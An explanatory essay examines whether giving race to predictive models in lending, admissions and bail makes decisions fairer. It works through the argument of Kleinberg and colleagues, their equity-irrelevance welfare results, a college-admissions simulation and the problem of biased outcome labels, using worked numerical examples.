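# Whether including race in a predictive model reduces unfairness: the argument of Kleinberg and colleagues

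## What it means to give a model race, and why the question arises

A predictive model is a statistical rule that uses known facts about a person to estimate something unknown, such as whether that person will repay a loan. Lenders use such models to decide who gets credit, courts to judge the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, and doctors to choose whom to test for a disease. Developers commonly leave race out, and in US lending the law requires them to. Although most people would call this fair, it is harder to say whether it makes the decisions fairer, partly because "using race" can refer to several quite different practices.

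*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examines a US platform that makes personal loans online, using software to approve and price every loan without human intervention. Such a company starts with records of old loans, its *training data*, which show what each application contained and whether the borrower repaid. A program searches these records for the rule that best predicts default from the contents of the application. Those contents are the model's *inputs*, and they include income, debts, credit history and perhaps thousands of less obvious items. When somebody new applies, the rule produces a *score*, the model's prediction for that person, such as a 12% chance of default. To turn scores into decisions, the company picks a *cutoff*, the score above or below which it selects a person. For example, it might lend to everybody under 15% and refuse the rest.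 The cutoff can be the same for all applicants or differ by group.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) calls the program that searches the old records the "trainer" and the rule it produces the "screener". The paper says people often overlook this distinction. It matters for race because giving race to the trainer and giving it to the screener are separate choices.

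A lender wants to know whether an applicant would repay a loan, which is the *outcome of interest*. Its training data contain only the *measured outcome*, which is whether people who got loans missed payments. The two outcomes can differ much more in other settings. For example, a tool that courts use to judge the risk of new crimes usually predicts new arrests, which depend on where the police look as well as on who breaks the law.

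*Calibration* means that scores match observed rates, so about 20% of people with a score of 20% have the outcome. A model can be calibrated for the whole population but miscalibrated within each group. Suppose applicants with a score of 20% are split evenly between two groups, and 15% of those in the first group default, compared with 25% of those in the second. The overall default rate is 20%, but the score is too high for the first group and too low for the second. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing equitable algorithms*, regard calibration as a fairness principle in its own right, because decisions based on calibrated scores treat similarly risky people similarly.

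### Why leaving race out seems fair

Race, like sex, is a *protected attribute*, a characteristic on which discrimination law restricts decisions. For credit in the US, the main such law is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the 1974 version of the Act covered only sex and marital status. Congress added race in 1976, along with colour, religion, national origin, age and some other grounds.

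Borrowers in those years typically applied in person at a bank, where a loan officer had discretion over the decision. Coots and colleagues think a ban on considering race was a natural response to this discretion. The response makes sense because no one can directly observe a loan officer's motives. People lie about their motives and, as Kleinberg and colleagues stress in their 2019 paper, often do not know them.

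The ban seems easy to enforce in software, because a developer can delete the race column. This produces a *race-blind model*, which does not receive race as an input, though other inputs may carry information about it. Computer scientists call this approach "blinding" or "fairness through unawareness". A *race-aware model* receives race as an input.

Leaving race out of a model has an appeal beyond convenience. If two applicants submit identical files and differ only in race, a race-blind model gives them the same score, while a race-aware model may not. Many people consider this a decisive reason to exclude race, and their view is not naive.

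It also matches one of the two ideas of discrimination in US law. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, as when a lender marks applicants down for being Black. *Disparate impact* means unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face. For example, refusing loans to everyone from certain postcodes without a good business reason may cause disparate impact, even if nobody at the lender thinks about race.

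Deleting the race column is a defence against a charge of disparate treatment but does little about disparate impact. How much that matters for US credit is in dispute. In its April 2026 rule, the CFPB argued that the credit statute does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule in October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from an organisation that represents them.

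### Why deleting race does not remove it

A *proxy* is an input that partly stands in for a protected attribute, as a postcode can for race. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) lists surnames, occupations and ZIP codes as proxies. Some proxies work alone, while others work only in combination. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of a browsing history, which can reveal a visitor's gender even though no single website reveals much about the visitor.

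An ordinary-looking variable can act as a proxy for race, as a case from student lending shows. Earnest, a US lender, refinanced student loans using a model that included the "Cohort Default Rate" of the applicant's college, which is the average rate at which that college's borrowers default. The US Department of Education publishes this figure, which contains nothing about the applicant's race. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement document in the case, using it made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to lose out on approvals and loan terms. Earnest denied the allegations and agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle these and other claims. ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) dates the settlement to 10 July 2025. Earnest's staff had picked the model's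 variables and weights by hand, so proxies can cause problems even without machine learning.

Whether the college's default rate was a proxy depends on the definition, and definitions differ a lot. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* cites one from the US Federal Reserve, under which an input is a proxy only if its power to predict the outcome comes solely from its association with the group. A college's default rate would probably not be a proxy under that definition, since it may well reflect the job prospects of all its graduates. It is a proxy under the looser definition above. Anyone who promises to remove proxies should therefore say which definition they are using.

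US regulators themselves use proxies for race. Outside mortgages, lenders generally may not ask applicants about race, so officials checking for discrimination estimate it using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. As *Identification of Latent Group Effects under Conditional Calibration* (2026) explains, this method takes a person's surname and location and returns the probability that they belong to each racial group. If those two fields are informative enough for a government audit, a flexible model with thousands of inputs would very likely pick up a good deal about race too, even without the surname.

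Many developers try to remove proxies for race as well as race itself, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* notes that policymakers may expect them to. But nearly everything useful to a lender correlates with race to some degree. Kleinberg and colleagues ask how a lender would judge risk without income, assets or repayment history.

Proxies let in only some racial information, so they are a poor substitute for race where race would help. The same 2019 paper gives the example of a college that asks for letters from high-school teachers, some of whom write weaker letters for students of one race than those students deserve. An equally warm letter then signals a stronger student in that group. If race is among the inputs, the training program can detect that these students earn better college grades than their letters would suggest, and the model can raise their predicted grades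 to match. Without race, the model must treat equally warm letters the same way, except to the extent that some proxy separates the groups, so the teachers' bias carries over into its predictions.

### The 2018 claim and the 2016 theorem

In *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economists Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan generalize this kind of reasoning. They argue that hiding race from a predictive model is misguided and may harm the people this is meant to protect. In their view, a decision-maker who cares about fairness should change how they use the predictions, for instance by setting different cutoffs for different groups, without changing the prediction method. They support this with a short formal argument and an example from college admissions.

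Readers often confuse this argument with a better-known result that shares two of its authors. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) addressed a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Critics had found that its errors affected Black and white defendants differently. Defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. The paper's theorem shows why both claims could be true.

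"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" considers three fairness conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group. The average score should also be the same in each group among people who turn out to have the outcome, and the same in each group among people who turn out not to have it.

A small example with loans is enough to see the conflict. Take two groups of 100 borrowers, and suppose 20 default in group A and 40 in group B. Calibration means that the scores in each group must add up to the number of defaults, so they total 20 in A and 40 in B. Now write *x* for the average score of borrowers who repay and *y* for the average score of those who default. The other two conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. That gives

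80*x* + 20*y* = 20 for group A,

60*x* + 40*y* = 40 for group B.

If the two groups default at different rates, the only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. This is perfect prediction, where everyone who repays has a score of zero and everyone who defaults has a score of 100%. If the groups default at the same rate, the two equations become the same equation, and even a model that gives everybody an identical score meets all three conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal default rates.

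The impossibility theorem covers race-blind scores, race-aware scores and a judge's hunches alike, so it gives a lender no reason either to include race or to leave it out. The paper that proves it makes no recommendation about how to settle conflicts between definitions of fairness, whereas the 2018 paper recommends how to build the predictor. Including race may well improve calibration within groups, which Chohlas-Wood and colleagues say race-blind models often lack, but it does not remove the trade-offs. If default rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect, at least one of the other two conditions will still fail.

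### Four places where race can enter

Race can come into a decision like the lender's at four points:

- Training: developers include the race of past borrowers in the data from which they fit the model.
- Prediction: the lender enters a new applicant's own race when it computes that applicant's score.
- Cutoff: the lender accepts members of different groups at different scores.
- Audit: someone compares scores, decisions or results by race, without feeding race into any decision.

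"Including race" can mean using it to train a model, to make predictions or to set cutoffs, and a good deal of the disagreement comes from mixing these up. Developers usually use race in both training and prediction, but they can also fit a model with race in the data and then score every new applicant as if they all had the same race. Cutoffs are a separate choice. A lender could use race-aware scores with one common cutoff, or race-blind scores with a different cutoff for each group. Both lenders use race, but they may well approve different people, and someone could consistently accept one practice and reject the other.

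The dispute over bail is largely about cutoffs. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) treats release decisions as a problem of maximising public safety subject to a fairness rule. Under several fairness rules being discussed at the time, the best policy detains defendants whose risk exceeds a cutoff specific to their race. Without a fairness rule, the best policy uses the same cutoff for everyone. Objections to race-specific cutoffs, even if sound, are not objections to using race as an input to the risk score.

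Auditing is the use of racial data that people most often forget. The platform that Coots and colleagues studied did not use race in underwriting, but later estimated applicants' race from their names so that someone could check the results. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General, Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. The settlement requires it to run fair-lending tests every year. A firm cannot run such tests if it keeps racial data from everyone, including auditors, because it worries about discrimination. Estimated race is also an unreliable substitute for recorded race. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that errors in the estimates can hide a real disparity or produce a spurious one.

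## The argument: rank people with race included, then set the cutoffs

The 2018 argument by Kleinberg and colleagues depends on separating the use of race in prediction from its use in setting cutoffs. They argue that a college that wants more minority students should build the same model as a college that cares only about grades, and that both should include race as an input. The colleges should differ only in whom they admit from the resulting ranking.

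Kleinberg and colleagues call this result "exceedingly simple", and they are right. The proof needs little more than addition.

### Swapping people within a group

Suppose a college has 500 places and applicants from a majority group and a minority group. The college wants students who will succeed, which could mean earning good grades, and it may also care how many of them come from the minority group. It has already picked 400 majority students and 100 minority students by some method, such as a race-blind model, a committee or a lottery.

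Suppose every applicant now has a race-aware score, the best estimate of their chance of success given both their file and their group. The 100 minority places go to the highest-scoring minority applicants, and the 400 majority places go to the highest-scoring majority applicants. Anyone who loses a place is replaced by a member of their own group with at least as high a score, because the replacement is in that group's top 100 (or top 400) and the person leaving is not. The class still has 100 minority students, and its expected number of successes, which is the sum of the admitted students' scores, cannot fall. That number rises unless the original class already had the highest total score possible with the same split.

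The same swap works whether a college wants 20 minority students or 200. For any class the college had in mind, admitting the top applicants in each group by race-aware scores gives a class with the same racial make-up and at least as many expected successes. The college's diversity preferences determine each group's cutoff but don't change how applicants are ranked within the group.

This proof compares classes with the same make-up, so it does not show that a minority group gains when a decision-maker switches to race-aware scores and keeps one cutoff for everybody. Sometimes the group loses. Coots and colleagues estimate that a model that included race and gender would have cut approvals of Black borrowers by 3 percentage points on the loan platform they audited.

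Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) reach much the same result in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* They look for the most accurate decisions that keep the gap between two groups' selection rates below some limit. They start with the decisions that would be most accurate without the limit. If the gap is too wide, the decision-maker accepts the highest-scoring rejected members of the disadvantaged group and rejects the lowest-scoring accepted members of the other group until the gap is small enough. They prove that a rule that ignores group membership but produces the same selection rates is never more accurate, and is equally accurate only if it makes the same decisions.

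They also point out a property they call "rational ordering", which means that within each group, people with better prospects always get in ahead of people with worse ones. This matters to individual applicants as well as to the college. Under a race-blind model, a strong minority applicant can lose a place to a weaker minority applicant, which does not seem to protect anyone.

### A worked example

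Suppose each application contains a single fact, which is either X or Y. X might mean strong test scores with modest course grades, and Y the reverse. The college knows from past students how often each type succeeds:

| Group | File | Applicants | Share who succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | X | 400 | 80% |
| Majority | Y | 400 | 60% |
| Minority | X | 100 | 50% |
| Minority | Y | 100 | 70% |

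A race-blind model has to score the two groups together. Of the 500 applicants with X, 320 in the majority and 50 in the minority would succeed, so every applicant with X gets a score of 0.74. Of the 500 with Y, 240 in the majority and 70 in the minority would succeed, so every applicant with Y gets 0.62. With 500 places, the college admits everyone with X, which gives it 400 majority students and 100 minority students, of whom 370 succeed.

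A race-aware model gives four different scores. The order is now majority X (0.80), minority Y (0.70), majority Y (0.60) and minority X (0.50). The top 500 are the 400 majority applicants with X and the 100 minority applicants with Y. That class has 320 + 70 = 390 successes, 20 more than before, and still has 100 minority students.

All 100 minority places have gone to different people. The blind model is calibrated for the whole pool, since 74% of applicants with X do succeed, but it ranks minority applicants in exactly the wrong order. The majority makes up four-fifths of the data, so the pooled scores follow the majority's pattern.

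Any common cutoff between 0.60 and 0.70 produces the better class, so the college has not yet needed separate cutoffs. Separate cutoffs would let it use the gain to admit more minority students instead. The next minority applicants on the list have X files and a 50% chance of success, and each would displace a majority applicant with an 80% chance. Each swap lowers the expected number of successes by 0.3. Starting from 390, the college can make 66 swaps and still expect slightly more than the blind model's 370. It can therefore choose 20 more expected successes, 66 more minority students, or something in between.

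The advantage shrinks if the college admits more minority applicants. If it admits all 200, it gets 360 successes with either model, because it no longer has to choose among minority applicants and both models rank the majority applicants the same way.

In the example, the 100 minority applicants with X lose their places when the college adopts race-aware scores, even though their group's total does not change. If the college then admits 66 of them after all, it turns away 66 majority applicants with better prospects. The proof does not establish whether such trades are acceptable, only that a college willing to make them can do so with a smaller loss in its admitted students' prospects if it uses the race-aware ranking.

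### How a blind model gets the order wrong

If a blind model understates every minority applicant's chances by ten points, it still ranks them in the right order relative to each other, and lowering the minority cutoff by ten points gives the same class as a race-aware model. So for a decision-maker who can set separate cutoffs, including race in the ranking helps only where the blind model puts members of the same group in the wrong order.

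This can happen when an input means different things in different groups, like the letters from biased teachers. In their 2019 paper, Kleinberg and colleagues describe a firm that wants to send its most lucrative clients to the salespeople who will sell the most. It predicts future sales from past sales and managers' ratings. The ratings add useful information to past sales for men, but the managers discriminate against women and give them all the lowest possible rating.

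A model that didn't include sex would probably still use the ratings, because they help predict sales for half the workforce, and so it would underpredict women's sales. With sex included and enough data, the model would use the ratings for men and ignore them for women. No one would have to identify the managers' bias beforehand, because the correction comes from the sales figures, but those figures have to be sound. If managers had also kept good clients away from women, women's sales would be too low as well, and the model would reproduce that bias.

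Their other main example is false arrests. In a hypothetical city that is half white and half Black, both groups commit crimes at the same rate, and the police arrest everyone who commits one. Some officers also discriminate, so half of all arrests of Black residents are false. A court uses prior arrests to predict who will fail to appear for a hearing.

In a hypothetical city, the average white resident has one prior arrest and the average Black resident has two, one of them false. Everyone starts with a 10% risk of failing to appear, and each genuine arrest adds 4 points, while false arrests add nothing. Both groups then have a true average risk of 14%. A race-aware model would add 4 points per arrest for white residents and 2 for Black residents, giving each group an average score of 14%. A race-blind model must add the same number of points per arrest for everyone. If it adds 2 points,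 and the scores are right on average for the city, they average 13% for white residents and 15% for Black residents. Excluding race therefore allows the police's bias to create a difference in predicted risk.

Kleinberg and colleagues also offer an example that they admit is more controversial. Two college applicants score 1,100 on the SAT, a US admissions test. One comes from New Trier, a suburb of Chicago where the median family income is $145,000. The other comes from Englewood, a poor and violent Chicago neighbourhood. The researchers argue that the score must have taken more effort and persistence in Englewood, and that a model without information about the applicant's disadvantage has to treat the two scores as if they took the same effort and persistence.

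This is a weaker argument for using race, because a college can put family income, school and neighbourhood into a model without including race. If those inputs capture the difference, race adds nothing. Whether the Englewood student will earn better grades should also be checked in the data, since hardship may well continue at college. The examples of the managers and the police are more persuasive because the distortion in them depends on sex or race itself.

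A blind model can also rank people wrongly through proxies. Suppose minority students do somewhat worse at a college for reasons unrelated to where they live. A blind model may still mark down applicants from mostly minority postcodes. Two equally promising minority applicants would then get different scores if only one of them lived in such an area. If the model included race, it would no longer give postcode that weight.

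### The welfare version

The exchange proof starts from a class that somebody has already chosen. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, the same four people who wrote the 2018 paper, start instead from what society wants and derive the best way to choose. Their paper, *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (2020, revised 2021), makes the decision-maker a "social planner", economists' name for an imaginary official who shares society's goals.

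The planner can admit only a fixed fraction of the population and wants to maximize

Welfare = Σ *ψ*(*g*) × *θ*(*g*, *w*) × *t*(*g*, *w*) × *P*(*g*, *w*).

The sum runs over every type of applicant, where a type is a combination of group *g* and other characteristics *w*. *P* is the type's share of the population, and *t* is the fraction of the type that the planner admits. *θ* is the type's average outcome of interest, such as productivity or repayment. *ψ* is the group's weight. A planner who weights the disadvantaged group at 1.25 and everyone else at 1 counts a success in the disadvantaged group as worth a quarter more than a success elsewhere.

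Proposition 1 in the paper gives the solution. The planner does not know *θ*, so she predicts it from the data, including group membership. She multiplies each prediction by the weight for that person's group, ranks everyone by the result, and admits people from the top until the places run out. No other choice does better, because giving a place to someone lower on the list instead of someone higher would reduce welfare.

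Let *τ* be the weighted value of the last person admitted. The planner admits people whose prediction times *ψ* is above *τ*, or equivalently, whose prediction is above *τ*/*ψ*. With *τ* at 0.75 and the weights just mentioned, the cutoff is 0.75 for most people and 0.60 for the disadvantaged group. The weight affects the cutoff but not the prediction, so a planner with a strong preference for equity would train the same model on the same data as a planner with none. Rambachan and colleagues call this "equity irrelevance".

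In the worked example, raising the minority's weight from 1 has no effect until it reaches 1.6, where a minority applicant with X is worth 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8, as much as a majority applicant with X. Above 1.6, the planner admits all 200 minority applicants. When there are only a few types of applicant, a small change in a group's weight can have either no effect or a large one. In the 2018 paper, welfare depends on the class's average performance and on the share of the class that comes from the disadvantaged group, which suits a college that wants a particular share. Both versions lead to the same ranking within each group.

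The weights don't have to depend on race. If the planner cares more about people from poor families, for example, the cutoffs vary with family income instead, and the rest of the result still holds. Equity irrelevance is therefore not an argument for racial preferences. A planner who weights everyone equally still includes race in the model, because it improves the predictions.

Computer scientists have usually started instead by defining a fair prediction function, for example as one that selects equal proportions of each group, and then searched for the most accurate function that fits the definition. Rambachan and colleagues object that a function can satisfy such a definition and still lead to unequal results once somebody acts on its predictions. They would rather state a preference about results directly.

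The welfare formula leaves out the errors themselves, which some people care about. They would want a medical test, for example, to be about equally accurate for each group. In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and Mu (2021) consider designers with a wide range of views, including one who cares only about narrowing the gap between two groups' error rates. They find that adding group identity to the inputs lowers the error of the worse-off group, whatever the designer's view. Such results rest on the principle that more information cannot hurt someone who is free to ignore it. This principle can fail when somebody else chooses the algorithm. A ban on group identity may then help, unless the other inputs are "group-balanced", meaning that the algorithm that is best for each group makes fewer errors on that group than on the other.

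### What the argument assumes

In a shorter paper, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, concede that their equity irrelevance results are "limited by their assumptions" and may not apply everywhere. Some of these assumptions are explicit, while others are implicit in the welfare formula:

- Whoever builds the model and sets the cutoffs shares society's goals. A firm that wanted to keep a group out could use the same information to do it.
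- The decision-maker may set a different cutoff for each group. With a common cutoff, race-aware scores still give the most successes, but the decision-maker has to accept whatever racial make-up results.
- People agree on the outcome of interest. Rambachan and colleagues ask whether society's interest in bail decisions ends with misconduct by the people released. If the harm of jailing someone also counts, a ranking by risk of misconduct is incomplete.
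- If the data record something other than the outcome of interest, the planner has beliefs about how the two relate and corrects the predictions accordingly. The mathematics allows any beliefs, but wrong ones will lead to wrong corrections.
- The training data are a random sample of the population. Bail records break this assumption, since courts learn whether people return only if a judge released them, and judges may release some groups less readily than others.
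- The other inputs do not reveal anyone's group with certainty. The authors need this mainly for their results on regulating firms. If a file did give away the applicant's race, a flexible enough blind model would in effect be race-aware already.
- One person's outcome does not depend on who else gets in, and people do not change their behaviour in response to the rule.
- Only results count. Someone who thinks it wrong to judge people by race, whatever the results, has an objection that no choice of weights can express.

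The assumption that the data are a random sample is often false, but its failure also harms race-blind models, so it is more a reason to distrust the data than to leave race out. The assumptions of separate cutoffs and shared goals matter more, because the claim that a decision-maker can reach any racial make-up with the least loss in performance depends on both.

Datasets often contain few records for minorities, which makes predictions for them noisy. Rambachan and colleagues reply that this is no problem for their planner, who does the best she can with the data she has. That is true of an ideal statistician, who would give little weight to a pattern based on a few dozen people, but a real developer may use a method that gives such patterns too much weight. The "race-aware score" in the exchange proof is the best estimate given race, which a poorly fitted model may not produce even if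 it includes race.

### The test on college admissions

Kleinberg and colleagues tested the idea on American students in their 2018 paper, and the 2019 paper describes the exercise in more detail. They used the National Education Longitudinal Study of 1988 (NELS:88), in which the US Department of Education followed a nationally representative sample of eighth-graders into their mid-twenties. The researchers kept those who took part in the final survey in 2000 and had attended a four-year college. They compared 4,274 white students with 469 Black students.

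The models predict whether a student's college grade point average (GPA) will fall below 2.75, roughly a B-minus. About 18% of the white students and 31% of the Black students fell below that mark. The inputs include high-school grades and scores on tests that the survey itself gave, because the public version of the data has no SAT scores. The researchers then simulated a college that admits half of all the students.

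Kleinberg and colleagues built three models. The blind model had no information about race. The second used inputs preprocessed so that Black and white students had the same average on each one. The third used race to make its predictions. For each model, they ranked Black and white students on separate lists, admitted students from the top of the Black list until they reached a target share of Black students in the class, and filled the remaining places from the top of the white list. Repeating this for different targets traces a curve, with the share of Black students in the class on one axis and the share of students with low grades on the other.

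The race-aware model gave the best results along the curve. When 14% of admitted students have a GPA below 2.75, Black students make up 7% of the class under the blind model, 11% with preprocessed inputs and 19% under the race-aware model. They are about 10% of the students in the data, so at the same standard of grades they are under-represented under the blind model and admitted at nearly double their share under the race-aware model.

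Kleinberg and colleagues attribute the difference to mis-ranking. High-school results relate to college grades differently for Black and white students, but the blind model has to use one relationship for both, and nine-tenths of the data come from white students. They sorted the Black students into ten equal bands of predicted risk, once by each model. Some students fall in the second-riskiest band under the blind model but in the safest band under the race-aware one. A college using blind scores would reject them and admit Black students with worse prospects. The same error occurs in the worked example, where the blind model ranks minority applicants with X above those without it.

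This account would explain why the preprocessed model falls in the middle. Equalizing the groups' averages keeps inputs from standing in for race, which removes one source of misordering. But the model still applies the same relationship between inputs and grades to everyone, so equalizing doesn't help where a test score predicts grades differently in each group.

The small Black sample limits how much these results can be trusted. The 469 Black students are spread over 100 combinations of bands (ten by ten), an average of fewer than five each, so the most dramatic disagreements between the models may involve only a handful of people. A race-aware model must also learn what is distinctive about Black students from those 469 records. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) analyzes this kind of problem mathematically. It shows that the losses from limited data can fall very unevenly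 on different groups, even with an estimation method that is optimal in the worst case, and that the precision of comparisons depends on the inverse square root of each group's sample size. By that measure, the uncertainty for the Black students is about three times that for the white students.

Half of the 4,743 students is about 2,370 places, and a 19% Black share of those is about 450. Unless survey weights change the count, this class includes nearly all of the 469 Black students, so the order in which a model ranks them hardly matters. A college that used the blind model but insisted on 19% would admit almost the same Black students. It would probably admit similar white students too, since white students dominate the data behind both models. Its share of low grades would be perhaps a percentage point higher than 14%. The race-aware model's advantage is therefore very large when measured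 by racial make-up and fairly small when measured by grades. Both can be true because the curve is probably quite flat, so a small improvement in prediction allows a large change in who gets in.

That change also requires separate cutoffs. The figures of 7%, 11% and 19% come from colleges that rank Black and white applicants on different lists. They do not show what would happen if a college added race to its model and held everyone to the same score, so a decision-maker who cannot use separate cutoffs should not expect similar gains.

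The students entered eighth grade in 1988, and the link between school results and college grades may have changed since then. All of them had been admitted to a four-year college, so the sample leaves out applicants whom every such college rejected. They also attended many different colleges, where the same GPA can reflect quite different work. If Black and white students tended to go to colleges with different grading standards, some of the difference the race-aware model picked up would come from the colleges rather than the students.

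## Checking whether the outcome being predicted is itself biased

In the example of the biased managers, a model that included sex could correct for women's low ratings because it learned from sound sales figures. If the firm had no sales figures and trained its model to predict the ratings themselves, including sex would do harm, because the model would accurately predict that women get the lowest rating.

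### Three faults that look alike

When a model gives one group worse scores, the cause may be any of these:

- A biased input: something the model uses, such as a teacher's letter, understates one group's prospects.
- A biased measured outcome: the record that the model predicts, such as arrests, distorts the outcome of interest.
- A real difference: past injustice has left one group with worse prospects, and the data report this correctly.

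In machine learning, a *label* is the outcome that developers train a model to predict, so researchers call bias in the measured outcome "label bias". *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes biased inputs as statistically straightforward to handle if the labels are sound. It finds no perfect solution to label bias, which it calls "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning".

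*Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples that show why the difference matters. In one, men and women do equally well on the final test of a music course. A model predicts the result from an earlier test, which every talented man passes but only 90% of talented women do. If the model doesn't use gender, its average predicted chance of passing is 4 percentage points lower for women than for men. Adding gender removes this gap. The predicted chance rises from 10% to 14% for women who failed the early test and falls from 90.5% to 90.3% for women who passed it.

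In the other example, reviewers score job applicants. Degrees in maths and statistics are equally valuable and earn 5 points each, but the reviewers unfairly add a point for men and subtract one for women. Four-fifths of the mathematicians are men and four-fifths of the statisticians are women. A model that uses only the degree predicts 5.6 for maths and 4.4 for statistics, so women's average prediction is 0.72 points below men's. A model that also uses gender predicts 6 for every man and 4 for every woman, which widens the gap to 2 points, the full size of the reviewers' bias.

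Kleinberg and colleagues note in their 2019 paper that students from badly funded schools may send in weaker applications and earn lower first-year grades. This difference in grades is real, so a model that predicts it is correct, and raising the predictions would make them less accurate. A college that wants to respond to the difference should change its cutoffs or weights instead.

It is sometimes unclear whether a difference between groups is real or a fault of measurement. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* treats loan default as a sound label because failure to pay is what the lender worries about. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, include credit scoring in a list of fields with biased labels, because repayment depends on income and therefore on unequal pay and employment. Both positions make sense, because one concerns whether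 a loan will be repaid and the other concerns what repayment shows about the borrower. Unequal pay affects whether people repay, so a lender predicting default should count its effect, but the same effect makes repayment a poor measure of how conscientious somebody is.

### Equal offending, unequal arrests

Suppose a court has 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants. Half of each group have a file that suggests a high risk of reoffending, and half a low-risk one. Defendants with the same kind of file reoffend at the same rate, regardless of race. The police catch two-thirds of the Black defendants who reoffend and one-third of the white ones.

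| Group | File | Reoffend | Rearrested (race-aware score) | Race-blind score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Risky | 45% | 30% | 22.5% |
| Black | Safe | 15% | 10% | 7.5% |
| White | Risky | 45% | 15% | 22.5% |
| White | Safe | 15% | 5% | 7.5% |

A race-aware model trained on rearrests gives Black defendants twice the score of white defendants with the same file. An auditor who compared these scores with arrest records would find them perfectly calibrated in both groups.

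If the court can detain a quarter of the defendants, the race-aware scores lead it to detain only the 500 Black defendants with risky files. Black and white defendants with risky files get the same race-blind score, so choosing among them by lottery would detain about 250 of each. Either way, everyone detained has a 45% chance of reoffending, so detention prevents 225 offences on average. In this case, including race puts the whole burden of detention on Black defendants without preventing any more offences.

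Leaving race out works here only because nothing else in the files indicates a person's race, and in real files something usually does. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports experiments in which biased labels did the most damage on datasets whose inputs were strong proxies for the protected attribute. On two datasets with weak proxies, even the maximum label bias did not significantly change the fairness measure.

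The race-aware scores still rank people correctly within each race, because the police miss the same share of offenders with risky and safe files. The court could therefore correct its decisions by setting the white cutoff at half the Black one. This follows the 2018 recommendation of race-aware scores and separate cutoffs, though here the cutoffs correct a measurement error rather than reflect a preference for equity. This would fail if policing also varied within each race, such as by neighbourhood.

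How closely real arrests resemble the example seems to depend on the crime. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that unequal enforcement is not a major factor. A tool that predicts arrests for violence is therefore less likely to reflect unequal enforcement than one that predicts arrests of any kind.

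### The reply: use the biased data, then adjust

Rambachan and colleagues' answer to this problem depends on what the planner in their welfare model believes, before she sees any data, about how measured and true outcomes relate.

Under Proposition 2, she should ignore the data only if, given her beliefs, she would learn nothing about the true rates from the measured ones. Bias against a group is no reason to discard the data, just as a thermometer that always reads ten degrees too high is still useful to someone who knows about the fault. She can learn even from a measured outcome that tends to fall when the true one rises.

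By Proposition 3, if the training set is large enough, the planner loses nothing by working in two steps. She first builds the most accurate predictor of the *measured* outcome, with group membership among the inputs, and then uses her beliefs about the measurement bias to convert its predictions into predictions of the true outcome. In the arrest example, she would divide Black defendants' scores by two-thirds and white defendants' scores by one-third. Scores of 30% for Black defendants and 15% for white defendants would both become 45%, and scores of 10% and 5% would both become 15%, which are the true rates.

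This is mathematically correct, but the planner cannot get the two-thirds and the one-third from arrest data, however many records there are. The same arrest rates would appear if the police caught half of the offenders in both groups and Black defendants really did reoffend twice as often, at rates of 60% and 20% compared with 30% and 10% for the other group. Rambachan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the data only partly determine the true rates.

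Wrong beliefs about policing can distort the planner's estimates either way. If she assumes equal policing when it is unequal, she carries the police's bias into her estimates. If she assumes unequal policing when it is equal, she erases a real difference and estimates a 45% rate for white defendants with risky files when their true rate is 30%. Proposition 3 holds in both cases because it concerns what follows from the planner's beliefs, not whether they are true.

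Many developers skip the conversion and treat a prediction of arrest as a prediction of crime. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show that adding an input can then make a model worse. Write *Y* for the outcome of interest, *Y′* for the measured outcome, *Z* for the extra input and *X* for the other inputs. If the prediction is linear in *Z*, then leaving *Z* out reduces the squared error in predicting *Y* whenever

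Cov(*Y*, *Z* | *X*) and Cov(*Y′*, *Z* | *X*) have opposite signs.

In words, among people with the same other inputs, *Z* is associated with a higher measured outcome but a lower true outcome, or the reverse.

Their main example of such an input is neighbourhood. If two people have identical arrest records but one lives in a heavily policed area, that person probably committed fewer offences, so is probably less likely to offend again, but is more likely to be rearrested. A model trained on arrests will wrongly rate that person as the more likely to reoffend if it includes neighbourhood. A more general version of the theorem also covers inputs unrelated to the true outcome, like race in the table above. However, extra inputs do generally help if the measured outcome differs from the true one only by independent random noise.

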